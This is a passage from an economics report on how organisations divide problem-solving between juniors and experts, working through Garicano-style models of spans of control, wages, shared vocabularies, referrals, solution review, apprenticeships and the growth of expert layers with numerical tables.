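If juniors solve half their problems (p = 0.5) and their questions are quick to answer (h = 0.3), the expert should help when she can answer more than 0.15/0.85, or about 18 per cent, of what they ask. If she can answer 40 per cent, she solves 1.33 problems by helping and 0.7 by working on her own. If she can answer only 10 per cent, she solves 0.33 by helping and 0.55 on her own.

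If each question takes much longer, at h = 0.8, helping solves more problems only if the expert can answer more than 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent, of the questions. The expert who could answer 40 per cent should now go back to working on her own problems, because she solves 0.7 per unit of time that way, compared with 0.5 if she helps.

The smallest answer rate that makes helping worthwhile also depends on how much juniors can do alone:

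| Junior solve rate p | h = 0.3 | h = 0.6 | h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 43% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 13% | 29% |
| 0 | any | any | any |

The threshold falls as juniors solve less. If juniors can solve almost nothing, few of the problems an expert could take on herself would be easy either. At p = 0 she solves the same share q of her own problems and of juniors' questions, but each question takes her only a fraction h of the time, so she solves more problems by answering questions, even if she can answer only one in ten.

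The condition assumes that the expert can also solve the problems her juniors can. In Garicano's best arrangement she never learns to solve those common problems, so her own work would yield only (1 − p)q, and she should help whenever h is below 1. Most real experts started out as juniors, so the first, stricter condition is more realistic.

It also assumes that the juniors are already employed and that the only question is what the expert should do with her time. An organisation about to hire them also has to count their pay.

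### What a junior costs

Let w be the cost of a junior for the time she spends on one problem, as a fraction of what a solved problem is worth. With the expert's help, a junior's problem gets solved with probability p + (1 − p)q. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write the expert's earnings as the value of everything her team solves minus the wages she pays, which in this notation comes to

(p + (1 − p)q − w) / (h(1 − p))

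because one expert can help 1/(h(1 − p)) juniors. She gains from having a team if this is more than the p + (1 − p)q she would earn by herself. If juniors cost exactly what they could produce alone, so that w = p, this simplifies to the earlier condition, q/h > p + (1 − p)q.

Juniors who cannot solve anything alone still need a salary. With p = 0, the team pays only if

(q − w)/h > q

which is the same as q > w/(1 − h). Suppose a junior costs a fifth of the value of a solved problem and each question takes the expert 0.3 of a problem's time. The expert can then help 3.3 juniors, and the team pays if she can answer more than 29 per cent of their questions. If she can answer half, each junior brings in 0.5 and costs 0.2, so the team earns 1.0 after wages, twice what the expert would earn alone. If she can answer a quarter, each junior contributes 0.05 after wages and the team earns 0.17, so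 the expert is better off alone with 0.25. If she can answer less than a fifth, every junior she adds loses money.

At h = 0.8 the same juniors would never be worth hiring, because the expert would have to answer every question just to break even. If wages are ignored, an expert should always help juniors who can't solve any problems themselves (p = 0), even if she can answer almost nothing, but once wages count she needs a good answer rate, quick answers or very valuable problems. If a solved problem were worth five times as much, a junior's cost would fall from 0.2 to 0.04 of its value, and at h = 0.3 an answer rate of 6 per cent would be enough.

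In a market, w depends on what juniors could earn elsewhere. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg work this out for a population in which people differ in the share of all problems they can solve, and each person can be a junior, be an expert or work alone. If helping takes enough of an expert's time, the least skilled become juniors, the most skilled become experts and those in the middle work alone. They earn more that way than they would as juniors, and they don't know enough to run a team profitably.

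If skill is spread evenly from people who can solve nothing to people who can solve everything, the equations can be solved for particular values of h. At h = 0.8, people who can solve less than 58 per cent of problems become juniors, those who can solve more than 67 per cent become experts, and the 9 per cent in between work alone. At h = 0.9, the cut-offs move to 40 and 71 per cent, and almost a third of the population works alone. At h = 0.8, someone who can solve nothing still earns 0.13 as a junior, because her labour saves the expert a fifth of the time on each problem. The least skilled expert, who can solve a share q = 0.67 of problems, can pay her at most q(1 − h) = 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.13 without earning less than he would alone.

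### When nobody knows what will come up

All these calculations treat p and q as known, but a firm in a new line of work has to guess them. Suppose it expects λ = 1, trains everyone accordingly and gives each expert 6.2 juniors, but the work turns out to have λ = 0.5. The juniors pass 73 per cent of their problems to the experts instead of 54, so each expert gets 36 per cent more questions than she has time for. She can also answer only 60 per cent of them instead of 84, because more of them fall outside what she has learned. A firm that errs in the opposite direction has experts with spare time, who can work on problems of their own if they know enough about the common ones.

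The firm may also be wrong about which problems are common, not just how common they are. Suppose two faults each take a week to learn, and one comes up in 5 problems out of 100 and the other in 1. A junior who knows which is more common learns that one and solves 5 extra problems in every 100, while a junior who has to guess solves 3 on average. When training takes longer and there are many more possible faults than anyone could learn, training based on a guess might not be worth the time. It can then be better to teach juniors little at first and let an expert who sees everyone's questions find out which ones keep coming back.

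When a problem is new to everyone, people don't even learn much from failing to solve it. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes exercises, where the method is clear, from problems, where the solver has to invent approaches without knowing which will work. In the paper's model, a solver divides her effort among the approaches she has thought of and can spend resources to come up with another. Each approach is either valid or flawed. A valid approach succeeds at a random time, which is later on average if the problem is hard. She knows neither which approaches are valid nor how hard the problem is, so an approach that keeps failing may be flawed or may just need more time.

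Suppose an approach is as likely to be valid as flawed, and a valid one takes a week on average to succeed if the problem is easy and ten weeks if it is hard. If the solver knows that the problem is easy, a week without success cuts the chance that her approach is valid from 50 to 27 per cent. If she thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, the chance drops only to 39 per cent, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 58 per cent. If she then gives four other approaches a week each and they fail as well, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 84 per cent. Her first week of failure is now weaker evidence against her first approach, and the chance that it was valid goes back up to 44 per cent.

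Wu proves that a solver who doesn't know how hard a problem is does best by alternating between trying new approaches and returning to ones she had abandoned. If she knew how hard it was, she would never return to an abandoned approach. He also looks at an entrepreneur who shares the value of success with an investor. She tries fewer approaches than would be best for the two of them together, and spends too long on each.

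In the call-centre model, a junior can set herself a time limit because she knows how long easy tasks usually take, but she cannot do this for a kind of problem that nobody has solved before. If she asks an expert who also fails, neither can be sure whether a different expert would have known, whether they should have kept going, or whether nobody could have helped. An organisation can measure q over many questions, but it can learn little from q about any one question that the expert couldn't answer.

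### Problems too rare for one firm

Other problems are rare in one firm but familiar elsewhere. A machine shop's power supply may fail in a peculiar way once every three years. A specialist employed by that shop would use her training only once in that time, but if she served 150 shops, she would see about one case a week. Garicano argued that firms should therefore leave very rare problems to outside consultants. A consultant can spread the cost of learning over many clients, just as an expert inside the firm spreads it over many juniors.

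The tables at the start of this section indicate how large a firm must be to keep its own experts busy. At λ = 1, it takes about 285 people to occupy one third-layer expert full time. At λ = 0.5 it takes only about 70, because far more questions reach that layer. A firm of a hundred people with predictable work would keep such an expert busy about a third of the time, so it would do better to hire a consultant for those hours. A firm that size with unpredictable work could employ her full time. The model therefore suggests that consultants' clients should include many firms whose work is mostly routine.

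The theory leaves open whether an expert belongs to the firm. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) shows that the same people could help each other and earn the same in a firm, a consulting market or a referral market. In a referral market, people sell the problems they cannot solve to someone who knows more, much as a family doctor refers a patient to a surgeon.

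To use consultants well, a firm has to know which one to call. *Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems* (Carmona and Laohakunakorn, 2024) adds screening to Garicano's model. Screening a problem means finding out who can solve it without solving it. If screening takes as long as solving, the best organisation is Garicano's hierarchy. If it takes little time, juniors screen every problem that neither they nor the top managers can solve and send it straight to someone who can. They send the other problems they can't solve to the top managers. The paper is about the inside of an organisation, but a firm that hires consultants could divide its problems in the same way. An operator who recognises an electrical fault can call an electrician directly, without first taking up the foreman's and the engineer's time.

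This works because someone has seen the problem often enough to learn how to solve it. If a problem is new everywhere, consultants have no more experience with it than the firm's own experts, and they first need to learn how the firm works. The firm then has a larger h without a higher q.

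## What makes a question costly to ask, or leaves it unasked?

So far, each question has taken the expert a fraction h of the time a junior spends on a problem. That time covers several steps. The junior describes the problem, and the expert finds out whether she knows the solution. If she does, she explains it and later checks that it worked. If a junior's problem takes an eight-hour day and h is 0.3, a full answer takes 144 minutes.

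| Step | Expert's time | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Junior states the problem | 30 minutes | every question |
| Expert finds out whether she knows it | 60 minutes | every question |
| Expert explains the answer | 36 minutes | questions she can answer |
| Expert checks the result | 18 minutes | questions she can answer |

Garicano's model counts all 144 minutes for every question, even one the expert can't answer. If she instead stops as soon as she sees that she can't help, a question takes her 90 + 54q minutes on average, where q is the share of questions she can answer. At q = 0.8, that is 133 minutes per question and 167 per solved problem. At q = 0.2, it is only 101 minutes per question but 504 per solved problem, which is longer than the junior's working day. A junior who describes problems well therefore saves time on every question, while an expert who explains well saves time only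 on the questions she can answer.

Juniors also lose time when they ask questions, which the basic model leaves out. If a junior handles one problem a day, passes half of them to an expert, and spends a fifth of a day on each question, ten days of work takes her eleven.

Garicano and Prat suggest that help may take less time when the same people talk often. One likely reason is that they develop words for recurring problems.

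### A shared vocabulary

In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) model a shared vocabulary, which they call a code. A salesman meets customers with different problems and describes each one to an engineer. Each can learn only a limited number of words, so a word may have to cover several problems. The more problems it covers, the longer the engineer needs to find out which one the customer has. The best code has precise words for frequent problems and vague words for rare ones.

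Suppose the operators in the lathe section bring their foreman four kinds of fault. A loose belt accounts for 60 per cent of their questions, a worn bearing for 20, and a bent spindle and an electrical fault for 10 each. They have only two words, and the foreman needs ten minutes to consider each fault that a word might mean. If one word means "loose belt" and the other means "anything else", he spends 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 minutes on an average question. If each word covers two faults, he spends 20 minutes. With no words, he considers all four faults every time, which takes 40 minutes.

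If all four faults were equally common, the best two-word code would take 20 minutes instead of 18. Crémer and colleagues prove that less predictable work never makes the best code quicker to use, and usually makes it slower. A shop with varied work may therefore have both more exceptions and a higher h. The tables for the prototype shop show these two changes separately.

A milling section has the reverse frequencies, with 60 per cent of questions about electrical faults and only 10 per cent about belts. Its best code has a precise word for electrical faults and also takes 18 minutes per question. If the two sections share one code, the best has two words that cover two faults each, and every question takes 20 minutes. If they keep separate codes, a lathe operator who asks the milling foreman for help can't use either code, and he needs 40 minutes. The shared code saves time overall once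 more than about one question in eleven crosses between the sections.

If two sections keep separate dialects, the expert they share has to learn both, and her memory is limited too. Suppose everyone can learn four words. Two dialects of two words each fill the expert's memory, and each question takes 18 minutes. A single four-word code also fills it, but it names every fault exactly, so each question takes 10. Crémer and colleagues show that in their model, groups that share an expert should always share their whole code. They call this result too strong for real organisations, where experts usually know more words than juniors do, but they think it right that each extra dialect has a large drawback.

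An organisation can also hire a translator, who in the paper is a manager who learns both groups' codes and explains one group's problems to the other in the code that group uses. This works best when vague words cause moderate losses. If the losses are small, a common code is cheaper than the translator's salary, and if they are large, the groups do better not to cooperate.

Groups that use the same word differently may not notice that they need to ask. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq and killed everyone on board. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" but Army pilots did not, so the fighter pilots expected no American helicopters in the zone, and the Army pilots did not think the order for aircraft to stay out applied to them. Crémer and colleagues also describe the Broad Institute, a genomics research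 centre whose scientists and engineers could not understand one another. In 2002 and 2003 it adopted a common vocabulary from statistical process control, and its managers then spent less time on coordination. The evidence is an interview with the institute's director of sequencing operations.

### When a problem shows who can solve it

Labelling lets the junior know whom to ask, whereas a code lets the expert know what kind of problem she has. In the organisation of a thousand people described earlier, with λ = 1, juniors pass up 54 of every 100 problems. About one question in six then goes on to the next layer, so the 54 problems take about 64 consultations, ten of them with somebody who can't help. If each problem were labelled with who could solve it, juniors would go straight to that person and the experts would avoid those ten consultations.

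When each question goes to the right person, experts no longer need layers of hierarchy to protect their time and can work as specialists at the same level. Juniors should still learn the most common problems, because even a perfectly directed question takes up an expert's time.

Labels save time over passing questions up through the layers only if they are right more than about 81 per cent of the time. This assumes that a wrong label leads to one extra consultation, after which the specialist sends the question to the right colleague. Labels are often less accurate than that where knowledge is tacit and problems are hard to sort beforehand.

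Layers may still be useful for other purposes. *Generalists versus Specialists in Organizations* (Ferreira and Sah, 2001), an early working draft, models an organisation that has to decide whether to go ahead with a project that depends on several activities. Specialists each understand one activity precisely, while generalists understand several less deeply. When a specialist reports to a generalist, the report loses accuracy, and it loses more the wider the gap between the activities they cover. Specialists end up at the bottom and generalists at the top, though neither group is more talented. Middle managers, who cover some activities but not all, pass on reports that the top could not have understood directly.

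Suppose a specialist covers one activity, a middle manager covers two, and the top manager covers four. Suppose also that the error in a report grows with the square of the gap between the number of activities the sender and the receiver cover. If the specialist reports directly to the top manager, the error is 3² = 9 units. If the report goes through the middle manager, the total error is 1² + 2² = 5 units. If the error grew only in proportion to the gap, it would be 3 units by either route, and the middle manager would not reduce it.

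Ferreira and Sah's specialists send information up the hierarchy because only somebody above can weigh it against information from elsewhere, whereas Garicano's juniors send up problems they can't solve. A generalist manager can't help a vibration specialist who is stuck on a vibration problem, so the specialist has to look for another vibration specialist. But the manager is the right person to ask whether better vibration control is worth delaying the whole order. Many real managers get both kinds of question and may be good at answering only one.

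### Asking too little and asking too much

One operator may not call the foreman because she wrongly thinks she has fixed her lathe. Another, less sure of herself, may call him about faults she could have fixed. The next table compares them with a junior who always asks at the right time. All three can solve half their problems, the expert can solve 80 per cent of the rest, and h is 0.3.

| Juniors | Problems passed up | Span | Share of problems solved | Solved problems per head |
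|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when they should | 50% | 6.7 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Fail to notice a fifth of their failures | 40% | 8.3 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Also pass up a fifth of what they could solve | 60% | 5.6 | 90% | 0.76 |

Needless questions lower output slightly because they take up expert time. Unnoticed failures lower it more, and 10 per cent of the overconfident juniors' work is faulty without anyone knowing. Yet their expert has the largest team, so ranking the groups by juniors per expert would put the worst-performing group first.

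Experts can also be overconfident, or unwilling to admit ignorance. If an expert gives a wrong answer instead of saying she doesn't know, the question never reaches the next layer, where someone may well have known the answer. The organization then loses the value of solving the problem as well as the time she spent on it.

### When people gain by not asking

Juniors may also keep a problem they know someone else would handle better, because they earn more that way. Garicano and Santos studied this conflict in *Referrals* (2004), with examples from professions such as law, where people often have to choose between handling a client and passing the client on. A lawyer who has examined a case knows what it is worth. A more skilled lawyer would get more out of a valuable case, but she can't judge its worth before taking it on, and the first lawyer can't see how hard she works on it afterwards.

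A fixed price for referrals works well when the more skilled lawyer refers. She keeps the valuable cases and sells the small ones, which is also the best division of work. It fails when the less skilled lawyer refers, because any price high enough to make him give up a valuable case will also make him hand over the poor ones.

He can ask for a share of the fee instead, but the specialist then earns only part of what her work brings in, so she works less. Suppose a case brings in 10 times the lawyer's effort, multiplied by skill, and the lawyer's net gain is that amount minus half the square of the effort. If the specialist, who has a skill of 1, kept the whole fee, she would put in an effort of 10 and bring in 100, for a net gain of 50. The lawyer who found the case has a skill of 0.75 and would net 28 if he kept it.

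| Share of the fee he asks for | Case brings in | He gets | Specialist nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 28 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 13 |
| 75% | 25 | 19 | 3 |

He never gets more than 25 by referring the case, so he keeps it. Keeping it is a waste unless the specialist has other work worth more than 22 to her.

Garicano and Santos allow for more elaborate contracts, in which pay can depend on the result in any way, and find that the first lawyer keeps the most valuable cases instead of referring them. The more a good case is worth, the more he gains by passing off a poor one as good. The contract can discourage this by paying him little when a case brings in little, but then the specialist gains by slacking and blaming the case. A contract that prevents both has to leave her working less than would be best, and this shortfall grows with the value of the case until he would rather keep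 it.

Garicano and Santos's remedy is a partnership, in which lawyers agree in advance who will handle which cases and how to split the income from all of them. Suppose each partner in the example gives the other 25 per cent of the income from every case, referred or not. The first lawyer now nets only 16 if he keeps the valuable case, so he prefers to refer it and get 19. The agreement also has to stop him from sending her poor cases, for instance by paying him nothing for a referral that brings in little. The drawback of sharing income is that he works less hard on the small cases he rightly keeps. Garicano and Santos prove that if the good cases are valuable enough, a well-designed partnership can get everyone to handle the right cases with the right effort.

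Another arrangement is a retainer, where the less skilled lawyer pays in advance for the right to hand over any case at a fixed price. He then hands over every case, including those he should have kept. A retainer can still be the best arrangement if most cases are valuable.

The accounting firm Andersen tried two ways of splitting income between its auditors and consultants. It began to offer consulting in 1954, when its auditors came across opportunities for it at their clients. At first, auditors and consultants shared all income equally. Auditors gladly referred consulting work to the consultants, but the consultants had little reason to work hard and could earn more elsewhere. In 1988 the partners separated the two groups' incomes, except that the more profitable group would give 15 per cent of its income to the other. Consultants now had a good reason to work hard, but auditors could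 keep all the income from a consulting job by doing it themselves, and some did. In 1998 the consultants asked for arbitration to split the firm in two. Many other things happened at Andersen in those years, but this dispute fits the model closely.

Lawyers who could not handle a referred case themselves have no such conflict. Garicano and Santos report that law firms in international referral networks usually charge each other nothing for referrals, since a firm gains nothing by keeping a case in a country where it can't practise. Garicano and Santos expect partnerships to form between people whose skills overlap enough that one is tempted to do the other's work. A junior and the expert just above her are in that position whenever the junior can make a passable attempt at a problem.

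### Selling advice when nobody can see what anyone knows

In a market for advice, the buyer can't easily tell how much the expert knows, and the expert can't tell how hard the question is. *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge* (2015), by William Fuchs, Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, finds that when people trade advice one question at a time, the wrong people ask, which wastes expert time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg discuss the paper in their survey.

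Suppose an expert can solve 90 per cent of all problems, and her time on each question is worth 0.6 of a solved problem. Beginners solve 40 per cent alone, so she can answer (0.9 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 83 per cent of their questions, which makes them worth her time. A more skilled worker solves 80 per cent alone. The problems he has left are much harder, and the expert can answer only half of them, too few to be worth her time. If she offers to buy unsolved problems from beginners at 0.2 each, the skilled worker will also sell her his, since they are otherwise worthless to him. She can't tell his problems from the beginners', so she buys them and loses 0.3 on each of his.

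The paper's remedy is a contract that people sign before they meet any problems. The expert employs the juniors, owns what they produce and pays them by results. Suppose she pays 0.44 for every problem a junior attempts, plus a bonus of 0.25 for each one solved without help. A beginner earns 0.54, more than the 0.40 she would make alone. The skilled worker would earn 0.64 in the same job but makes 0.80 alone, so she doesn't take it. The expert answers questions only from her own staff. Because of the bonus, juniors don't send the expert problems they can solve themselves.

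The contract also discourages people from posing as experts. Someone who can solve only half of all problems would collect 0.50 per junior and pay out 0.54. She would bear that loss herself, because the juniors' pay doesn't depend on whether her answers are right.

### When solved problems need checking too

These contracts depend on everyone being able to see whether a problem has been solved. In a machine shop, somebody can measure the part. When checking is harder, the expert may have to review work that juniors believe they have finished, as well as answer their questions.

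Let k be the expert time needed to review one solution, measured, like h, as a fraction of a junior's time on a problem. If all the juniors' solutions are correct but she has to review them anyway, each problem takes her h(1 − p) for questions plus kp for reviews. Her span becomes

n = 1 / (h(1 − p) + kp)

The table uses h = 0.3.

| Junior solve rate p | No review | k = 0.1 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
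| 0.5 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 16.7 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 66.7 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

If the expert doesn't review juniors' solutions, training juniors from a solve rate of 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the span by ten. If a review takes a third as long as a question, the same training less than doubles the span, and no amount of training can raise it above 1/k = 10. If a review takes as long as a question, training has no effect on the span. If it takes longer, better juniors take up more of the expert's time than worse ones. The same formula applies to solutions from an AI system.

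The purpose of a review is to catch mistakes, so the formula also has to count them. Let m be the share of problems that juniors get wrong without noticing. The expert now reviews a share p + m, and each mistake she finds becomes a question after all. If she catches them all, the span is

n = 1 / (h(1 − p) + k(p + m))

For the overconfident juniors above, p is 0.5 and m is 0.1. If k is 0.1, full review cuts the span from 8.3 to 4.8. Solved problems per head still rise slightly, from 0.73 to 0.74, because the expert now answers the questions the juniors failed to ask. If k is 0.2, the span falls to 3.7 and solved problems per head fall to 0.71, so a firm that counted only solved problems would skip the review.

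That calculation values a faulty solution at zero, the same as a dropped problem. But a faulty part may ruin the machine it goes into. At k = 0.2, review is worthwhile if each undetected fault does damage worth more than about a quarter of a solved problem.

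## How do exceptions become routine work?

Garicano's model assumes that every problem is new, so an expert's answer solves one problem and has no further use. If problems recur, workers can reuse an answer instead of asking the expert again.

### Remembering the answer

Suppose each problem takes a junior a day and each question takes the expert a quarter of a day, so h is 0.25. New juniors solve 20 per cent of their problems, so one expert can help 1/(0.25 × 0.8) = 5 of them. Half of the problems they can't solve come from ten recurring faults, each of which causes 4 per cent of all problems. The other half are one-off problems. The expert can answer every question, and juniors remember every answer they get.

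A junior has a 4 per cent chance of meeting a given fault on any one day. After t days, the chance that she still hasn't met it is 0.96^t, so her solve rate is

p = 0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.96^t)

| Days worked | Junior solve rate p | Juniors per expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 25 | 46% | 7.4 |
| 50 | 55% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 59% | 9.8 |
| No limit | 60% | 10.0 |

The span and the number of solved problems per expert both double. Output per head rises only from 5/6 (0.83) to 10/11 (0.91), because five out of six people were already working on problems of their own. Juniors' learning from answers is therefore most useful where experts are scarce.

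A firm in a new line of work doesn't have to guess what to teach its juniors, because they usually run into common faults before rare ones.

Juniors can learn only what the expert knows, though. If she can explain only five of the ten faults, p levels off at 40 per cent and the span at 6.7, because juniors keep asking about the other five. If they remembered which faults she couldn't explain, they would ask only about the oddities and she could again help ten juniors, but a fifth of all problems would stay unsolved.

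The questions that remain may also be harder. If each one takes the expert 0.4 of a day instead of 0.25, her span at p = 0.6 falls from 10 to 6.3.

### Writing the answer down

When each of the five juniors learns separately, the expert explains every fault five times. For ten faults, that is 50 explanations of two hours each, or 100 hours. If she spends another hour writing a note after first explaining each fault, and the juniors can follow her notes, she needs 30 hours. The juniors also learn faster, because each can use the notes on faults the others have met. After 20 days they know as much as a junior learning alone knows after 100.

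Whether a rare fault is worth a note depends on how many people will read the note. Suppose a fault causes one problem in a thousand. A junior who deals with 240 problems a year will meet it 0.24 times a year on average, so a note that takes the expert an hour to write saves her about half an hour a year. With twenty juniors, the same note saves her almost ten hours a year.

Notes also remain when people leave. Without them, a new junior starts at a solve rate of 20 per cent, and the expert has to explain all ten faults again. But an operator has to find the right note without knowing what is wrong with her lathe. If she searches for "shaking", she will miss a note that the engineer filed under "resonance". Some of what the foreman knows, such as how a failing bearing sounds, may be impossible to write down.

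### Advice in a call centre

The examples above depend on juniors asking questions and remembering what they hear. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, tested both in a field experiment at an American company whose agents sell television, phone and internet services to callers. The company assigns calls to agents at random, so differences in sales come mostly from the agents. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48 per cent more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

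The experiment ran for four weeks in the summer of 2017 and covered 653 agents in two offices. The researchers randomly assigned the agents' 52 managers and their teams to four groups. Every agent got a randomly chosen partner, and screens in the office showed how much each pair had improved. The control group got nothing more. In the meetings group, agents filled in a worksheet about their difficult calls, discussed them with their partner and wrote down the advice they got. Agents who handed in the worksheet could have a free lunch with their partner later in the week. In the prize group, each pair competed with two others for a weekly prize worth about $50. The pair whose revenue per call had risen most won. The last group had both meetings and prizes.

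| Group | Agents | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Twenty weeks after the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 186 | no change | no change |
| Meetings | 158 | +24% | 18–21% above control |
| Prizes | 135 | +13% | no detectable difference |
| Meetings and prizes | 174 | about the same as meetings alone | 18–21% above control |

Another 83 agents in an office 600 miles away, who knew nothing of the experiment, did no better or worse than the control group. The journal version, published later in 2020, reports an average gain from meetings of more than 15 per cent, so the 24 per cent figure may be too high.

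The prizes seem to have made people work harder while the prizes lasted. The gains from meetings continued afterward, as they should if agents had learned something, and were larger for agents with a good partner. In the months after the experiment, agents with below-average sales who had been paired with a strong partner earned about $22 more per call, and those who had been paired with a weak one earned $8 more. The gap between weak and strong sellers was initially $26. Strong sellers who had weak partners lost nothing.

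About four in five of the worksheets that recorded advice contained something specific, such as waiting to offer a discount until the caller has said what he needs. The rest had only general advice like "stay positive". Agents with specific advice on their sheets had larger lasting gains, but Sandvik and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, since nobody assigned the advice at random. No group got written advice without a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sheets alone would have worked.

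Agents could have had all this for free before. In a survey, 93 per cent could name three of the top sellers in their division, and they expected that advice would raise their sales. Yet most usually asked whoever sat next to them. One agent said she would "never have had the courage" to approach the star seller who became her partner. The model includes only the time a question takes, which mattered little here because agents have idle minutes between calls. Embarrassment seems to have been the larger obstacle, and a worksheet with instructions to ask removed some of it.

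The partners, though, were colleagues rather than experts in a layer above. Sandvik et al. measured sales but not how often agents went to their managers, who each had about 13 agents. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people retain the answers they get, but it provides little evidence on whether managers could then have run larger teams.

### Why a master may teach slowly

Star sellers gave up almost nothing when they shared a tip. A master craftsman has more to lose, because an apprentice who has learned the trade can leave and practise it elsewhere. The apprentice usually can't afford to pay for his training upfront. In the model in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), the master gives him some knowledge at the start and makes him earn the rest with his labour. Teaching him faster makes his labour more valuable to her, but it also leaves her less to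 teach, and he stays only to learn more.

A simplified version of the model shows how slowly she teaches. Let y be the apprentice's yearly output, where 1 is the output of someone who knows everything the master knows. Both discount the future at a rate r. If he leaves, he earns y a year for good, which is worth y/r. If he stays, he gets nothing until he finishes, after which he earns 1 a year. With s years to go, that is worth e^(−rs)/r to him now. He therefore stays only as long as

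y ≤ e^(−rs)

and the master teaches him exactly that much. His output then grows at the rate r, a schedule that Garicano and Rayo also describe in an earlier version of the paper.

In an apprenticeship of T years, the apprentice starts at e^(−rT) of full output, where r is the master's discount rate. His output grows at the same rate, so each year of his work has the same present value to her, and her total is T · e^(−rT). A longer apprenticeship gives her more years of his work, but she has to start him with less knowledge. Her total is highest when T = 1/r, and he then starts at e^(−1), or 37 per cent, of full output. This is Garicano and Rayo's "1/e rule".

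At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the apprenticeship takes ten years. The apprentice reaches 61 per cent of full output after five years and 100 per cent at the end. If the master taught him everything on the first day, his work would be worth ten years of full output in today's terms. Under her schedule, they each get 3.7 years' worth. The other 2.6 is lost because he produces less during the apprenticeship than he would have if fully trained.

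Impatience shortens the apprenticeship, which takes five years at r = 20 per cent and twenty at 5 per cent. If r is 10 per cent and the law limits the apprenticeship to five years instead of ten, the master has to start the apprentice at 61 per cent, and she earns 3.0 instead of 3.7 while he gets 6.1. Paying him a wage doesn't shorten it. If she has to pay him 0.2 a year, she still keeps him for ten years, but he starts at 49 per cent because he has less reason to leave and she can safely teach him more.

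In *Working to Learn*, Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo present a related model in which some slow training remains even if the trainee has a lot of bargaining power, as he might when masters compete for him. The trainee learns as fast as he can at first, for a constant wage. Later, the expert slows the training down and raises the trainee's pay. Their example is PhD students, who get a stipend and a lot of teaching in their first years and then have to work as research and teaching assistants. They describe the evidence for this as anecdotal.

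An expert who runs a team has the opposite incentive, since every fault her juniors learn to fix frees some of her time. In the shop with h = 0.25, this training lets her help ten juniors instead of five. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the juniors stay. If they tend to leave as soon as they are fully trained, she also has a reason not to write her knowledge down, because they could learn it all at once from a good handbook.

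### How layers form around a technology

So far, this report has assumed that experts already exist. *Organizing Growth* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg 2007, published in a journal in 2012) explains where they come from. When a technology is new, everybody works alone and drops the problems they can't solve. In the next period, some people notice that valuable problems are being dropped and learn to solve the most common ones. They drop some problems too, and in the period after that, others start to specialise in those.

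Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg assume that the economy can add only one layer per period, because nobody can tell beforehand which problems will matter. Experts on rare problems also need people below them who know enough to ask the right questions. For example, a radiologist who studies one kind of tumour is of little use until there are general radiologists and cancer specialists.

The next table shows the first few periods if λ = 1, c = 0.2 and h = 0.25. The last column gives the size of an organisation whose questions would keep exactly one top expert busy.

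| Period | Layers of experts | Problems juniors solve alone | Output per head | People per top expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 80% | 0.48 | – |
| 1 | one | 46% | 0.68 | 8 |
| 2 | two | 39% | 0.70 | 58 |
| 3 | three | 38% | 0.71 | 374 |

As in the earlier example, almost all the gain comes with the first layer. Juniors solve fewer problems alone with each period, since they have more people to ask. In the shop where juniors remembered answers, they solved more alone over time. The results differ because juniors in *Organizing Growth* have to pay for everything they learn and never learn by asking. In a real trade, juniors probably learn both ways, so the share of problems they solve alone could rise or fall as the trade matures.

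People can also invest in a better technology, but their knowledge of the old one is useless for it, so they have to start again without experts. If a new technology is 30 per cent more productive and costs 30 per cent more to learn, switching to it after period 2 lowers output per head from 0.70 to 0.62. One period later, output per head is 0.88, well above anything the old technology could have reached. In one of Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's simulations, people switch technologies every 21 periods. They invest little in the next technology at first and more as the switch approaches.

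Easier learning raises growth in all the simulations, because people need fewer layers and move on from each technology sooner. Help that takes less of an expert's time always makes people better off in the model, but it can lower growth or stop it. When help takes a lot of time, experts add little, and people move on to the next technology after a few layers. They also move on soon when help takes very little time, because the first layers bring nearly all the gain. When help takes a moderate amount of time, one more layer is always worth adding. The next technology is then so far off that nobody invests in it, and growth stops once the gains from new layers run out.

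This happens only if people care little about the future or inventors can't expect to earn much from their inventions. The first generations are better off because they did not pay for research, while later ones live with the old technology. The result comes from simulations with particular numbers, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg do not test it on data.

### The first years of a new field

If the model is right, a new field should start with people who do much the same work and have no designated expert to ask. Organisations with several layers should come later and be larger, since in the example it takes 58 people to keep a second-layer expert busy and only 8 to keep a first-layer expert busy.

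A small field may also need a long time to find out what its experts should know. Suppose one problem in a thousand is of a particular kind. Five people who each deal with 240 problems a year will need 20 months on average to see it twice, while a hundred people will need one month, provided they tell one another about the problems they dropped. In *Organizing Growth* everybody can see which problems went unsolved, but in practice people often keep quiet about them, which may delay the first experts.

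To show that firms start small, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite companies like Hewlett-Packard, which began in a garage, and plot the number of employees at six large computer firms. All six grew fast at first and more slowly later. But these firms are all well-known successes, the data start only when each firm went public, and headcount doesn't show how many layers a firm has.

They also use Rebecca Henderson's (1993) study of firms that made photolithographic equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns on semiconductors. Between 1962 and 1986 the industry went through five generations of machines, and a different firm led each one.

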